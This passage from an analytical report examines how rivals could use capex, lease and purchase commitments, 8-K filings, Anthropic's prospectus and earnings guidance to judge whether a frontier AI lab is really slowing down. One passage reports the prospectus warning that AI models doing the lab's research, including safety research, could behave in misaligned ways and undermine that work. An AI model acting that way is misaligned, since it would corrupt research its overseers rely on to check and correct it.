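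| Assets obtained under finance leases | 11.6 | 20.5 | 24.6 |
| Assets obtained under operating leases | 6.7 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Total | 62.8 | 92.9 | 145.1 |

Adding operating leases puts the reclassified leases back into the series. If Microsoft's explanation is right, operating leases should jump in the 2027 column, but the reclassification alone should leave the total about the same. This total includes offices and other rented property, so it is better for following one company over time than for measuring AI investment. It also needs checking for years before the reclassification, because in fiscal 2026 finance leases rose 20% while new leases of both classes together rose only 3%.

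The next step is to compare the rebuilt total with cash paid. If the total falls but cash paid does not, the company may have received fewer assets while paying old bills, or leased less and bought more. If cash paid falls but the total does not, the company may be moving from buying to leasing. Cash paid should include payments that have moved to another line, as with Microsoft's component purchases.

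Even a careful estimate of how much a company acquired has a margin of error. Microsoft's unpaid bills for property and equipment rose by $19.8 billion in fiscal 2026. Adding that to cash paid and finance leases gives an estimate of about $160 billion of assets acquired. Adding the year's depreciation to the rise in the balance-sheet value of its property and equipment gives about $142 billion. Unless a reader can explain the $18 billion difference, a $10 billion fall in capital expenditure is weak evidence of restraint.

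A fall is worth treating as a fall in spending only if it appears in both the rebuilt total and cash paid, is larger than that margin and lasts more than one quarter. Microsoft's July revision doesn't meet these conditions, because adding back the $15 billion returns the forecast to $190 billion. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and a 5% prior stays at 5%. On the earlier invented numbers, a reader who mistook the revision for an unexplained cut would have raised the probability from 5% to 17%.

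Confirming that a reported fall is real raises the probability of restraint only modestly, from 17% to about 20%. Accounting changes made up 0.02 of the 0.15 probability that an unrestrained company would report a cut. Ruling them out leaves 0.13 for the other explanations unrelated to restraint, which raises the likelihood ratio from 4 to about 4.6.

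## Reading lease and purchase commitments

Capex lags a company's decision to slow down because it reflects buildings and machines the company chose months or years earlier. The company usually signs contracts for them before it spends the money. A company that chose restraint would probably stop signing new contracts before its capex fell, so its disclosures about future leases and purchases could reveal the change while older orders were still arriving.

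The delay is longest for buildings. If Microsoft signs a finance lease today on a data center that opens in 2030, the lease will not appear in its capex until 2030. Until then, the company discloses it only in a note, as a lease not yet commenced (a signed lease whose term has not begun). Microsoft had $92.7 billion of these leases in June 2025 and $329.1 billion in June 2026.

A purchase commitment is a contract to buy goods or services later, such as chips, energy or cloud capacity. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft had $194.1 billion of them, mainly for data centers, and 87% of that was due within a year. A fall in purchase commitments would therefore suggest lower capex over the next few quarters, while a fall in uncommenced leases would mostly concern capacity some years away.

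### Where companies disclose them

The US lease standard requires a tenant to describe leases that have not begun if they create significant rights and obligations. Companies usually do this in a sentence or two at the end of the lease note. Microsoft's note for June 2025, reproduced in *Financial Statements and Supplementary Data*, gives one total, a range of start dates (fiscal 2026 to 2031) and a range of terms (one to 20 years). It has no yearly schedule or list of sites.

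Purchase commitments normally appear in a separate note on commitments and contingencies. Accounting rules require companies to disclose only a fairly narrow class of long-term contracts that they can't easily cancel, so companies differ in what else they include. Microsoft includes open purchase orders and take-or-pay contracts, which require payment whether or not the buyer uses the capacity.

Management's discussion of cash requirements brings these obligations together. Until 2021 the SEC required most companies to include a table of contractual obligations by due date. It now requires a discussion of material cash requirements, but Microsoft still includes a table. In June 2026 the table showed $34.6 billion of construction commitments and $443.5 billion of lease payments, in addition to the purchase commitments. The lease figure almost certainly includes the $329.1 billion of uncommenced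 leases disclosed in the note, so adding the two would count those leases twice. Subtracting them leaves $114.4 billion, which is roughly what Microsoft's $88.5 billion of recognized lease liabilities would be before discounting.

Companies also update these figures at different intervals. Microsoft gives a new lease total every quarter but had not updated its purchase and construction commitments since its June annual report, according to IT之家's *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛*. If it cancelled a large chip order in September, readers might not see the change in its reported commitments until the following July.

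### What five companies have promised

The five largest US spenders had about $1.09 trillion in uncommenced leases in mid-2026, according to figures Reuters compiled from company filings, which appear in The Spokesman-Review's *AI data-center race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026). The purchase figures for Meta and Amazon come from Tom's Hardware's *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*, and Alphabet's from a Bloomberg report relayed by Investor.bg's *Ангажиментите на Alphabet за бъдещи разходи растат до 811 млрд. долара* (2026).

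| Company | Leases not yet commenced, mid-2026 | Purchase commitments, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $329.1 billion | $194.1 billion, plus $34.6 billion for construction |
| Meta | $279.0 billion, plus $68 billion signed in July | About $349 billion |
| Oracle | $260 billion | No comparable figure |
| Amazon | $137.2 billion, including warehouses and aircraft | About $130 billion |
| Alphabet | $85.2 billion | $811 billion |

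By the end of September, Alphabet's purchase commitments had reached $924 billion, and it had another $152 billion of "pre-commencement leases and other obligations", a phrase Fitzgerald quotes from its earnings call. The $152 billion may include types of obligations that the table's $85.2 billion does not, so the difference between the two figures is not a reliable measure of new leases.

Alphabet's purchase commitments rose by nearly $500 billion in the June quarter and by $113 billion in the September quarter. The smaller increase is not a sign of restraint, because very large contracts arrive irregularly and Alphabet still signed enough in three months to replace the commitments it fulfilled and add $113 billion more. About $200.7 billion of the June total was short-term, roughly as much as Alphabet's capex forecast for the year. Some of that will go on energy, inventory and content licenses,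 but the amount suggests that Alphabet had already committed to much of its near-term spending.

Uncommenced data-center leases at the same five companies roughly doubled in less than a year. The ratings agency Moody's counted $662 billion at the end of 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and the total was about $1.3 trillion by October 2026. The combined figure would probably not have grown this much if several hyperscalers had quietly stopped reserving buildings.

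### The $3 trillion total

Headlines in the autumn of 2026 put the five companies' commitments at "over $3 trillion". The figure comes from a Bloomberg analysis published at the end of October, which was relayed in Chinese by IT之家 and in Romanian by Capital's *Giganții tehnologici au angajat peste 3.000 de miliarde de dolari*. It combines the $1.3 trillion of future lease payments with $1.9 trillion of other purchase commitments, and excludes leases that have already begun and debt.

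Similar totals cover different companies. In July, Bloomberg counted about $2.4 trillion for four companies, excluding Oracle, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*. Oracle's leases alone would account for a good part of the apparent increase. Morgan Stanley counted $1.1 trillion of uncommenced leases at the five hyperscalers and $1.7 trillion of purchases at those five plus the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). Including the chip makers risks counting the same hardware twice.

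Tom's Hardware calculated that four companies have nearly $2 trillion of purchase commitments. The sum includes $678 billion for Microsoft, but that is the company's total obligations, which are more than three times its purchase commitments.

The Bloomberg total also includes spending that has little to do with AI. Alphabet and Amazon have promised to pay for content licenses, and some of Meta's commitments are for consumer hardware. Cancelling a television contract could therefore lower the total without affecting any data centers.

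### What the totals hide

Some of these commitments may never become payments. Part of Microsoft's $329.1 billion still depends on contractual conditions, and Microsoft doesn't disclose how much, as BTW Media points out. For example, a landlord might fail to secure electricity, and the lease might then lapse even though neither company chose to slow down. Companies can also count cancellable contracts differently. For some agreements, Alphabet's annual reports have counted only the noncancellable part or the minimum cancellation fee. Dropping such a contract would lower Alphabet's reported commitments by much less than the value of the goods it no longer planned to buy.

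A wide range of start dates can hide a delay. Microsoft's leases begin between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2033. If the company persuaded its landlords to open every building two years later, it would have far less capacity in the meantime, but its total for uncommenced leases might not change. Late deliveries, which Amy Hood mentions in Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), have a similar effect. A lease on a late building stays in that total for longer, which keeps commitments high while capex falls.

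Lease length affects the reported commitment even more. Moody's found that hyperscalers were choosing shorter data-center leases, often five years instead of the traditional 10 to 15, according to GlobeSt (2026). Suppose a company plans to rent a building for 15 years at $100 million a year. Under a 15-year lease, it reports $1.5 billion of future payments. Under a five-year lease with two five-year renewal options, it reports $500 million for the same building and plan, because a tenant counts optional years only if it is reasonably certain to use them.

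Shorter leases make it easier to slow down later. Oracle's leases generally run for 15 to 19 years, and Oracle has warned that they may outlast its customer contracts. If an AI lab that rents from Oracle chose restraint, Oracle would still owe rent on its own leases, so its commitments would stay high.

### Meta's Louisiana venture

Meta has used a joint venture to keep most of its Hyperion data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, off its balance sheet. In October 2025 it announced that it would develop the site with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The partners expected the buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network equipment to cost about $27 billion. The funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and Meta, which had already begun the project, received about $3 billion. Bond investors supplied most of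 the remaining money.

US accounting rules would require Meta to put the whole venture on its balance sheet if it both directed the activities that matter most to the venture's results and stood to take a significant share of its gains or losses. Meta manages the construction and will be the tenant, but it concluded that it does not control the venture in this sense, so the venture's buildings and debt stay off its balance sheet. Fitzgerald asked where Meta's 20% will appear. Meta will probably record it as an investment in another business, as companies usually do with a minority share, and its contributions would then fall outside capex.

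Meta's first lease on the site runs for four years from 2029, with options to extend. At a hypothetical rent of $2.5 billion a year, Meta would report $10 billion of future payments, compared with $50 billion for a 20-year lease on the same buildings.

Investors would hardly have financed such a site on a four-year lease alone. Meta also gave a residual-value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves during that time and the site is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta must pay the venture the shortfall, up to a fixed limit. A tenant's lease liability includes only the part of such a payment that it will probably owe, so leaving may cost Meta much more than the lease total indicates.

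A rival would struggle to see Meta slow down at this site. Meta could decline to renew the lease in 2033 without any visible drop in its lease commitments, because the total may never have included the years after that. A payment under the guarantee would be better evidence that Meta had left. Before then, the best signal is Meta's server purchases. The venture pays for the buildings and Meta equips them, so those purchases should show whether Meta is filling the site with chips.

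### What a real retreat would trigger

A company that breaks a lease or cancels an order usually has to negotiate a fee, which it records as an expense. If it has already spent money on a site, it may also have to write off part of the site's value, which accountants call an impairment. Accountants often test for impairment across a group of assets that earn money together, so a half-built data center that the company keeps for later might not produce a charge. A site that it decides to sell at a loss probably would.

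Three items on Form 8-K cover these events.

| Item | Trigger | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | A material agreement made outside the ordinary course of business ends early, and the ending is itself material | The parties, the circumstances and any material penalty |
| 2.05 | The company commits itself to a plan to close or dispose of something, with material charges | The plan, the facts that led to it and the expected costs |
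| 2.06 | The company concludes that it must record a material impairment | The asset, the facts that led to the conclusion and the estimated charge |

Items 2.05 and 2.06 are especially useful to a rival because they require the company to describe what led to its decision, which the size of a cut alone doesn't show.

A multibillion-dollar cancellation could still avoid all three. Suppose Microsoft cancels a $20 billion chip order, pays a 10% fee and writes off $3 billion of work on the site meant for the chips.

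Item 1.02 applies only if the order falls outside the ordinary course of business. Under SEC rules, a contract is ordinary if it is of a kind that normally accompanies the company's business, with some exceptions. One exception covers contracts to buy property or equipment for more than 15% of the value of the company's fixed assets. Microsoft's property and equipment had a book value of $313.1 billion in June 2026, so a $20 billion order would be well below the threshold of about $47 billion. Another exception covers contracts on which the business substantially depends, but a company with several chip suppliers could argue that it doesn't depend that heavily on any single order.

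The $5 billion of charges would also have to be material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider them important. Accountants often start with a rule of thumb of 5% of pretax profit, which for Microsoft would be about $8.3 billion, and the charges come to 3%. Even a larger impairment might not need an 8-K, because Item 2.06 exempts a company that determines the charge is needed while preparing its next quarterly or annual report and discloses it there on time.

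SEC staff have, however, warned companies against relying on the 5% figure alone, since a small amount can matter for other reasons. A decision by Microsoft to slow its frontier AI work would interest investors far more than a $5 billion charge. Its lawyers might well advise disclosure if that was the stated reason for the cancellation, but they could justify silence much more easily if the company described the same cancellation as routine planning. The absence of an 8-K is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened, and slightly better evidence that there was no deliberate and important slowdown.

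### The lease cancellations of 2025

In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases with at least two landlords for US data centers totaling "a couple of hundred megawatts" of electrical capacity, and had stopped turning some preliminary agreements into leases. Microsoft replied that it might pace its building in some areas but still planned to spend more than $80 billion that fiscal year.

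In March the same analysts estimated that Microsoft had walked away from about two gigawatts of capacity in the United States and Europe over roughly six months. In April Microsoft confirmed that it was slowing or pausing some early-stage projects, including a $1 billion plan for three sites in Licking County, Ohio. Later that month analysts at Wells Fargo reported that Amazon had paused talks about some leases, mainly outside the United States. Kevin Miller, who ran data centers for Amazon's cloud division, called this routine capacity management and said the company's expansion plans had not fundamentally changed.

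Microsoft's capex dipped for one quarter before rising again, although the first figures seemed to confirm a retreat. It fell from $22.6 billion to $21.4 billion in the March quarter, then rose to $24.2 billion and $34.9 billion in the next two. Hood attributed the March quarter's shortfall against the company's forecast to the timing of lease deliveries and warned that Microsoft would be short of AI capacity beyond June. Amazon spent about $130 billion in 2025, after planning to spend about $100 billion.

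The cancellations would have been hard to find in Microsoft's accounts. At an assumed rent of $1.5 million a year per megawatt, 200 megawatts for 15 years would cost $4.5 billion. Microsoft had $117.0 billion of uncommenced leases in June 2024, so the cancelled leases would have been about 4% of the total. Much of the two gigawatts probably never appeared in the lease note, because Microsoft had not signed for it. TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cited construction and power delays as grounds for ending leases. A tenant with such grounds might pay no fee, which would remove the cost that makes a cancellation persuasive as a signal.

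The lease note did show a wider slowdown. Microsoft's uncommenced leases fell from $117.0 billion to $92.7 billion in the year to June 2025. BTW Media warns against treating a change in this balance as a count of new contracts, because some leases begin during the year and drop out of it. Adding back the leases that began gives a rough correction. The estimates below approximate those leases as the assets Microsoft obtained under new leases each year, multiplied by the ratio of total rent to lease liability in June 2025 (1.31 for finance leases and 1.11 for operating leases).

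| Billions of dollars, year to June | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommenced leases at the start | 42.1 | 117.0 | 92.7 |
| Uncommenced leases at the end | 117.0 | 92.7 | 329.1 |
| Leases that began, before discounting (estimate) | 22.7 | 35.6 | 37.4 |
| New leases minus cancellations (estimate) | 97.6 | 11.3 | 273.8 |

On this estimate, Microsoft's net new leasing fell by almost 90% in fiscal 2025. The scaling is crude, but even at $1.50 of rent per dollar of new lease assets, the 2025 figure would be only about $18 billion. Microsoft's own accounts show that the analysts were right about its pullback from leasing.

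A rival that saw Microsoft's cancellations as restraint and relaxed would have misjudged the race. TD Cowen thought Microsoft had more capacity on order than its forecasts required and had decided not to support some of OpenAI's additional training. OpenAI kept training, and in March 2025 it signed a contract worth up to $11.9 billion with CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. According to TD Cowen, two other frontier companies took over some of the capacity Microsoft had given up, Google abroad and Meta in the United States.

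Microsoft also returned to the market less than nine months after the Ohio pause. In the last quarter of 2025, Microsoft and Meta each added nearly $50 billion of future data-center leases, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026).

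## Reading an AI lab's own filings

When Microsoft pulled back from leasing in 2025, OpenAI found capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft's accounts could not show whether OpenAI's training had slowed. A lab's own accounts are better evidence because they include what it pays for computing from every supplier. They can also separate the computing used to serve customers from the computing used to develop new products, whereas a hyperscaler's capex records only the purchase of chips. US accounting rules put the cost of serving customers in cost of revenue and the cost of developing new products in research and development, so a lab that rents its computing has to divide the bill between them.

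The most detailed example from a US lab is the prospectus that Anthropic published on 26 October 2026 and amended on 2 and 10 November. The company has been listed since 19 November, and its first regular report should be the annual report for 2026, due by the end of March 2027.

### The computing bill

| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
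| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | 2.33 | 8.95 | Disclosed |
| Cost of revenue (serving paying customers) | 1.02 | 2.38 | Disclosed |
| Free access to Claude | At most 0.12 | At most 0.64 | Journalist's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use | At least 1.20 | At least 5.93 | Journalist's estimate |

Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's computing bill went to training, research and internal use, up from about 51% a year earlier. It reached these figures by subtracting the cost of revenue and a generous allowance for free users from the total bill. The remainder is a minimum, partly because cost of revenue may include some expenses other than computing.

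*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives a larger figure, reporting that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the same six months. That exceeds the company's entire computing bill, so it is probably the whole research and development expense, including salaries.

Even the $5.93 billion covers more than frontier training. It includes the cost of running Claude for Anthropic's own staff, which may be large, since Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September (Mint, *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, 2026). It also includes safety research, which Anthropic said took about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July (Wang and Soni, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, 2026).

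The safety share matters because Amodei wants developers to use the time gained by slowing down for safety work. If Anthropic raised the safety share from 6% to 30% while keeping its total research computing constant, computing for all other research would fall by about a quarter. That would be a considerable slowdown, but the accounts would look the same.

The first half of 2026 ended before Amodei's September essay, so these figures are a baseline for judging how Anthropic behaved afterward. A rival would want to see whether the research figure fell in later periods in dollars, not only as a share of the total, since gaining customers could by itself lower the share.

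### How management can move the split

Anthropic runs its computing as one shared pool and, according to Tom's Hardware, does not disclose how it decides the split among training, research and serving customers. Management can change the reported split by moving machines between uses or by changing how it divides the cost.

Suppose a lab rents two equally large clusters, one for $1 billion a quarter under a long contract and one for $2 billion a quarter at short notice, and uses half of its total capacity for research. Research costs $1.5 billion if the lab charges it the average price, but $1 billion if the lab assigns it the cheaper cluster. Switching from the first method to the second cuts the reported cost of research by a third without any change in the amount of training.

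Anthropic rents computing under both short-term and long-term commitments, at different prices. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the company's statement that third-quarter computing included $5.0 billion under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity. That was about half of the quarter's $9.86 billion computing bill. A lab must also choose how to classify machines it holds in reserve for busy periods. It could reasonably count them as a cost of serving customers, or as research if researchers use them overnight.

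Investors give management a reason not to understate research. They look closely at the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. A lab can raise that margin by charging more of its computing to research, but would lower it if it faked restraint by shifting research costs to serving customers. If Anthropic had shifted 5% of its first-half computing bill from research to serving customers, its research estimate would have fallen by 7.5%, but its margin would have dropped from 85% to about 83%.

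A rival can also compare the shift with revenue. If a lab moved machines from training to serving customers who had been waiting for capacity, revenue should rise, whereas relabeling the cost alone would not change revenue.

The total computing bill is harder to alter by moving costs between categories, but it is a poor guide to activity. Anthropic records the expense when computing capacity becomes available, whether or not it uses that capacity, and it buys much of it 12 to 18 months ahead. A training pause would not change that part of the bill. Anthropic buys short-term computing when demand exceeds its long-term capacity, so that part can change faster. The third-quarter bill was about $4.3 billion, or 77%, higher than the second-quarter bill, and it included $5.0 billion of short-term computing, which is more than the entire increase. The total can therefore rise or fall sharply with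 customer demand even if training stays the same.

### $900.9 billion of commitments

Anthropic left its total commitments blank in the October filing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) relays a MarketWatch estimate of up to $807 billion, and Tom's Hardware reached $782–807 billion by adding up the contracts Anthropic had described. A week later Anthropic published the total, $895.4 billion, and on 10 November raised it to $900.9 billion.

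The outside estimates were further from Anthropic's total than they appear. They included $125–150 billion of Google-designed chips due between 2028 and 2031, which Anthropic leaves out of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). They also included about $20 billion of AMD hardware with no fixed dollar commitment. Without those two items, the named contracts come to roughly $640 billion. More than a quarter of Anthropic's total must therefore come from other deals, or from costs such as interest, that a reader of the October filing could not have added up.

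EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) lists $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion due in the whole period to the end of 2030. Nearly all of the remaining $449 billion, about half the total, is due between 2031 and 2045.

Anthropic may never have to pay $213.8 billion, or 24%, of the $895.4 billion total. In the 2 November amendment, it said that this amount was subject to termination rights it could already use or to conditions that had to be met first, such as a supplier finding financing or getting regulatory approval. According to Cape Fear Advisors, only $4.3 billion of this amount falls in the year to September 2027. Almost all of Anthropic's near-term commitments are therefore firm, while its later plans are more flexible.

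The contracts differ greatly in how easily Anthropic can leave. The table combines Tom's Hardware's summary of the exit terms with Infobae's updated figure for Google.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic could leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased chips) | About $161.2 billion | Five years from each delivery | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
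| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | After a serious breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | $34.9 billion of it if Lambda fails to secure a building in time; otherwise after a breach or missed delivery |

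Anthropic kept adding capacity around the time of Amodei's essay. A confidential draft that Reuters saw in late September put the SpaceX contract at up to $84.5 billion and Microsoft's at $31.4 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Both figures were much larger in the October filing, and Anthropic completed the last of its SpaceX agreements that month, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports. This is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic had not chosen to slow the growth of its total computing power. It is much weaker evidence about training, because the company was also short of capacity to serve customers.

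The SpaceX contract could change soonest. It will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Either company can give notice on the first of the contract's two agreements from January 2027 and on the second from March. If Anthropic gave notice at the first opportunity, it would be out of both by the end of May, saving around $37 billion a year.

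If Anthropic's contract with SpaceX ended in 2027, a rival should not treat that as restraint without further evidence. Anthropic already plans to replace short-term computing capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as the latter arrives, and Cape Fear Advisors expects the SpaceX contract to be the first that Anthropic drops. SpaceX might also end the contract, perhaps to use the machines for its own models. Because an unrestrained Anthropic could easily leave the contract too, its exit would be weak evidence of restraint, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, unless its other capacity was late and customers were still waiting.

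### Why take-or-pay makes slowing expensive

Under a take-or-pay contract, a lab saves nothing by using less. Anthropic says of its agreement with Google, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," and its Amazon agreement has similar terms. In the September draft, about 80% of the $518 billion Anthropic then expected to spend was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

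Suppose a lab has promised to buy $10 billion of computing a year, then decides to slow its training and needs only $8 billion. If it paid by use, slowing down would save it $2 billion. Under a take-or-pay contract, it still owes the full $10 billion, so it has no financial reward for slowing down, and another training run looks almost free.

The commitments also put pressure on Anthropic to raise revenue. Kahn quotes the company's statement that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments, although many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. New models bring in much of that revenue, so delaying their release for long could make the commitments harder to meet.

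Under one financing deal, Anthropic can issue Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes (debt that holders can exchange for shares) to cover lease payments. The interest rate is normally 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest. A slowdown could trigger this penalty if it caused Anthropic to lose enough customers.

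A lab with take-or-pay contracts can still slow training if waiting customers would buy the freed capacity. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost $7 of revenue for each dollar of serving cost. The next customers might be less profitable, but the freed machines would probably earn more than they cost for a while. Under these contracts, a lab loses much more by leaving machines idle than by moving them from research to customers.

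According to EconoTimes, Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic planned its computing around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expected to beat about nine times out of ten. If so, the company could lose some revenue by slowing down and still meet its obligations in most cases. It has also secured some data center space early while waiting to buy chips until it knows how many it needs. Leaving those buildings partly empty would be cheaper than idling chips it had already agreed to rent.

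### Paying for idle machines

If a lab moves computing capacity from training to serving paying customers, a rival can't easily tell restraint from an ordinary business decision. Leaving the machines idle would be much stronger evidence of restraint, because an unrestrained lab with customers waiting would have almost no reason to do it. Idling 10% of Anthropic's third-quarter capacity would have cost nearly $1 billion in that quarter, before counting lost revenue. The company would have to pay again every quarter, so the evidence would stay current even though its leaders might later change their minds.

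Suppose, using invented numbers, that one restrained lab in ten would knowingly pay for idle machines while turning customers away, but only one unrestrained lab in 500 would. The likelihood ratio is 50, so seeing a lab do this would raise the probability that it is restrained from 5% to about 72%. The evidence is this strong only if the lab is turning customers away. If demand has collapsed, perhaps one unrestrained lab in 20 would have idle machines, which lowers the ratio to 2 and the resulting probability to about 10%.

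Anthropic records the same expense whether a machine is busy or switched off, so its accounts would not show that machines were idle unless it reported the unused capacity or a shortfall payment separately. Without that disclosure, a rival could only look for a combination of signs: the computing bill keeps rising, revenue stalls, customers still face usage limits and the lab has stopped buying short-term capacity. Technical faults could also cause some of these signs, so an explicit statement would be much stronger evidence than the pattern.

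Anthropic could afford to idle most of its machines for a limited time. It had $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal, and raised roughly $105 billion more through the listing and the private share sale. Together, these sums would cover the $70.7 billion due in the first year more than three times over. But the commitments from October 2027 to the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year, so Anthropic could not keep the machines idle for long without another source of money.

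### Anthropic's statements on slowing

Anthropic's warnings about AI in the prospectus are unusually severe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its reference to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warned that its models increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behavior could undermine that work. It added that its ability to measure whether the models are aligned may decline.

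These warnings are weak evidence of restraint, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits and can describe a danger while continuing to create it. Statements about spending and releases are more informative. In the September draft, Anthropic called safety efforts "resource-intensive" and their returns unclear, but did not disclose how much it spent on them. It also described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of model releases as inherent to staying at the frontier, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to slow down on its own.

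Zvi concluded from the filing that Anthropic would slow down only along with the rest of the industry, but he also thinks the company understates its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On listing day, Amodei made a less conditional promise to pace training and deployment, and he added that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure, Hindustan Times reports.

The two positions may be compatible if Anthropic would delay an individual model it considered unsafe but would not slow its general pace unless others did. A rival should still give more weight to the prospectus, where false statements carry legal liability. It should therefore assign a low prior probability to a general slowdown at Anthropic while the rest of the industry is not slowing down. If the whole industry agreed to slow down, the rival should raise that prior, and so should assign a higher probability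 to restraint after seeing any given change in the accounts.

Anthropic has also limited what it means by slowing. Ten days after Amodei's essay, it released a new model, Opus 5.5. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* (2026), Anthropic explained that its call for a slower pace was largely about models that could fully automate AI research, which it expected developers to be able to train soon. Releasing today's models is therefore consistent with its stated position. But the research line in its accounts doesn't separate work on current models from work on the models it considers dangerous, so a rival could not use that line to check whether Anthropic was keeping to the distinction.

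### SpaceX, OpenAI and their counterparties

SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI lab xAI, also trains frontier models, and it has had to publish regular accounts since it listed in June 2026. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) nevertheless calls Anthropic the first publicly traded frontier AI company. SpaceX's accounts are less useful for judging restraint because they also cover rockets, satellites and the computing it rents to others. Anthropic has taken over the full capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis. SpaceX could therefore spend more on AI chips while training less itself, and any training it gave up might continue at Anthropic on the same machines.

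SpaceX's filings have revealed more about Anthropic. In May, five months before Anthropic published its own prospectus, SpaceX disclosed in its listing documents that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) reported the terms at the time. A supplier can therefore disclose a lab's largest contract while the lab's own accounts are still private.

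US accounting rules require a supplier to disclose the revenue from any customer that provides at least 10% of its total, though not the customer's name. SpaceX reported that "Customer B" provided $5.03 billion in the third quarter, or 34.5% of its revenue. Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The amount is close to the $5.0 billion of short-term computing that Anthropic reported for the same quarter, but neither company has confirmed the connection.

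If Bloomberg is right, a rival can check Anthropic's spending against SpaceX's revenue each quarter. If one fell sharply and the other didn't, that would suggest that Anthropic had changed suppliers or that one of the companies had changed its accounting. The comparison works only for a very large customer, and Anthropic's purchases from Amazon or Google might be too small a share of those companies' revenue to require a separate figure.

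OpenAI has published nothing comparable, since its listing papers are still confidential. Its 2025 accounts became public through a leak to the journalist Ed Zitron, which the Financial Times verified. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion, its costs as $34 billion and its operating loss as $20.92 billion. Almost half of the costs were payments to Microsoft.

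The leak gives rivals a baseline for 2025, but they would need later figures to detect a slowdown, and they can't count on another leak next year. Microsoft's accounts can partly replace leaked figures for that half of OpenAI's costs, but they would not show any work that OpenAI moved to another supplier, as it did in 2025.

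## Weighing earnings guidance

A company's accounts show what it has spent or promised to spend. A rival that wants to know what the company plans to spend next year has to rely on guidance, which can reveal a slowdown months before the accounts do. But executives risk much less by giving a wrong forecast than by reporting a wrong result.

### What the law asks of a forecast

No US rule requires a company to forecast its spending, but the safe harbor in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies that do. Investors cannot win damages over a failed forecast if the company identified it as a forecast and gave meaningful cautions (specific reasons why the result might differ). Even without such cautions, investors have to prove that whoever made the forecast knew it was false. Most appeals courts that have considered the question treat these as separate protections,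 so meaningful cautions can protect even a forecast that the executives did not believe.

The Act covers forecasts of capital expenditure and statements of management's plans, so it would cover a company's statement that it planned to train its next model more slowly. On its October call, Microsoft gave the usual cautions, referred listeners to the risk factors in its filings and said it accepted no duty to update its forecasts.

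The safe harbor does not stop the SEC from bringing its own case. It also does not cover financial statements or initial public offerings, so it did not protect Anthropic's prospectus. Investors can sue a company over a materially misleading prospectus without proving that it meant to mislead them. A forecast in a prospectus can be misleading if the company did not believe it or left out facts that undercut it, but not just because it turns out wrong. Companies going public usually leave out numerical forecasts to avoid this risk. Now that Anthropic is listed, the safe harbor should cover the forecasts on its earnings calls.

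If a company announces a slowdown in frontier training and does not carry it out, its legal risk depends on what it said and where it said it.

| Statement | Where it appears | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| "We plan to slow down next year" | Earnings call | The safe harbor will usually defeat investors' lawsuits if the cautions are specific |
| "We plan to slow down next year" | Listing prospectus | No safe harbor; the company may be liable if it had no such plan or left out facts that contradicted it |
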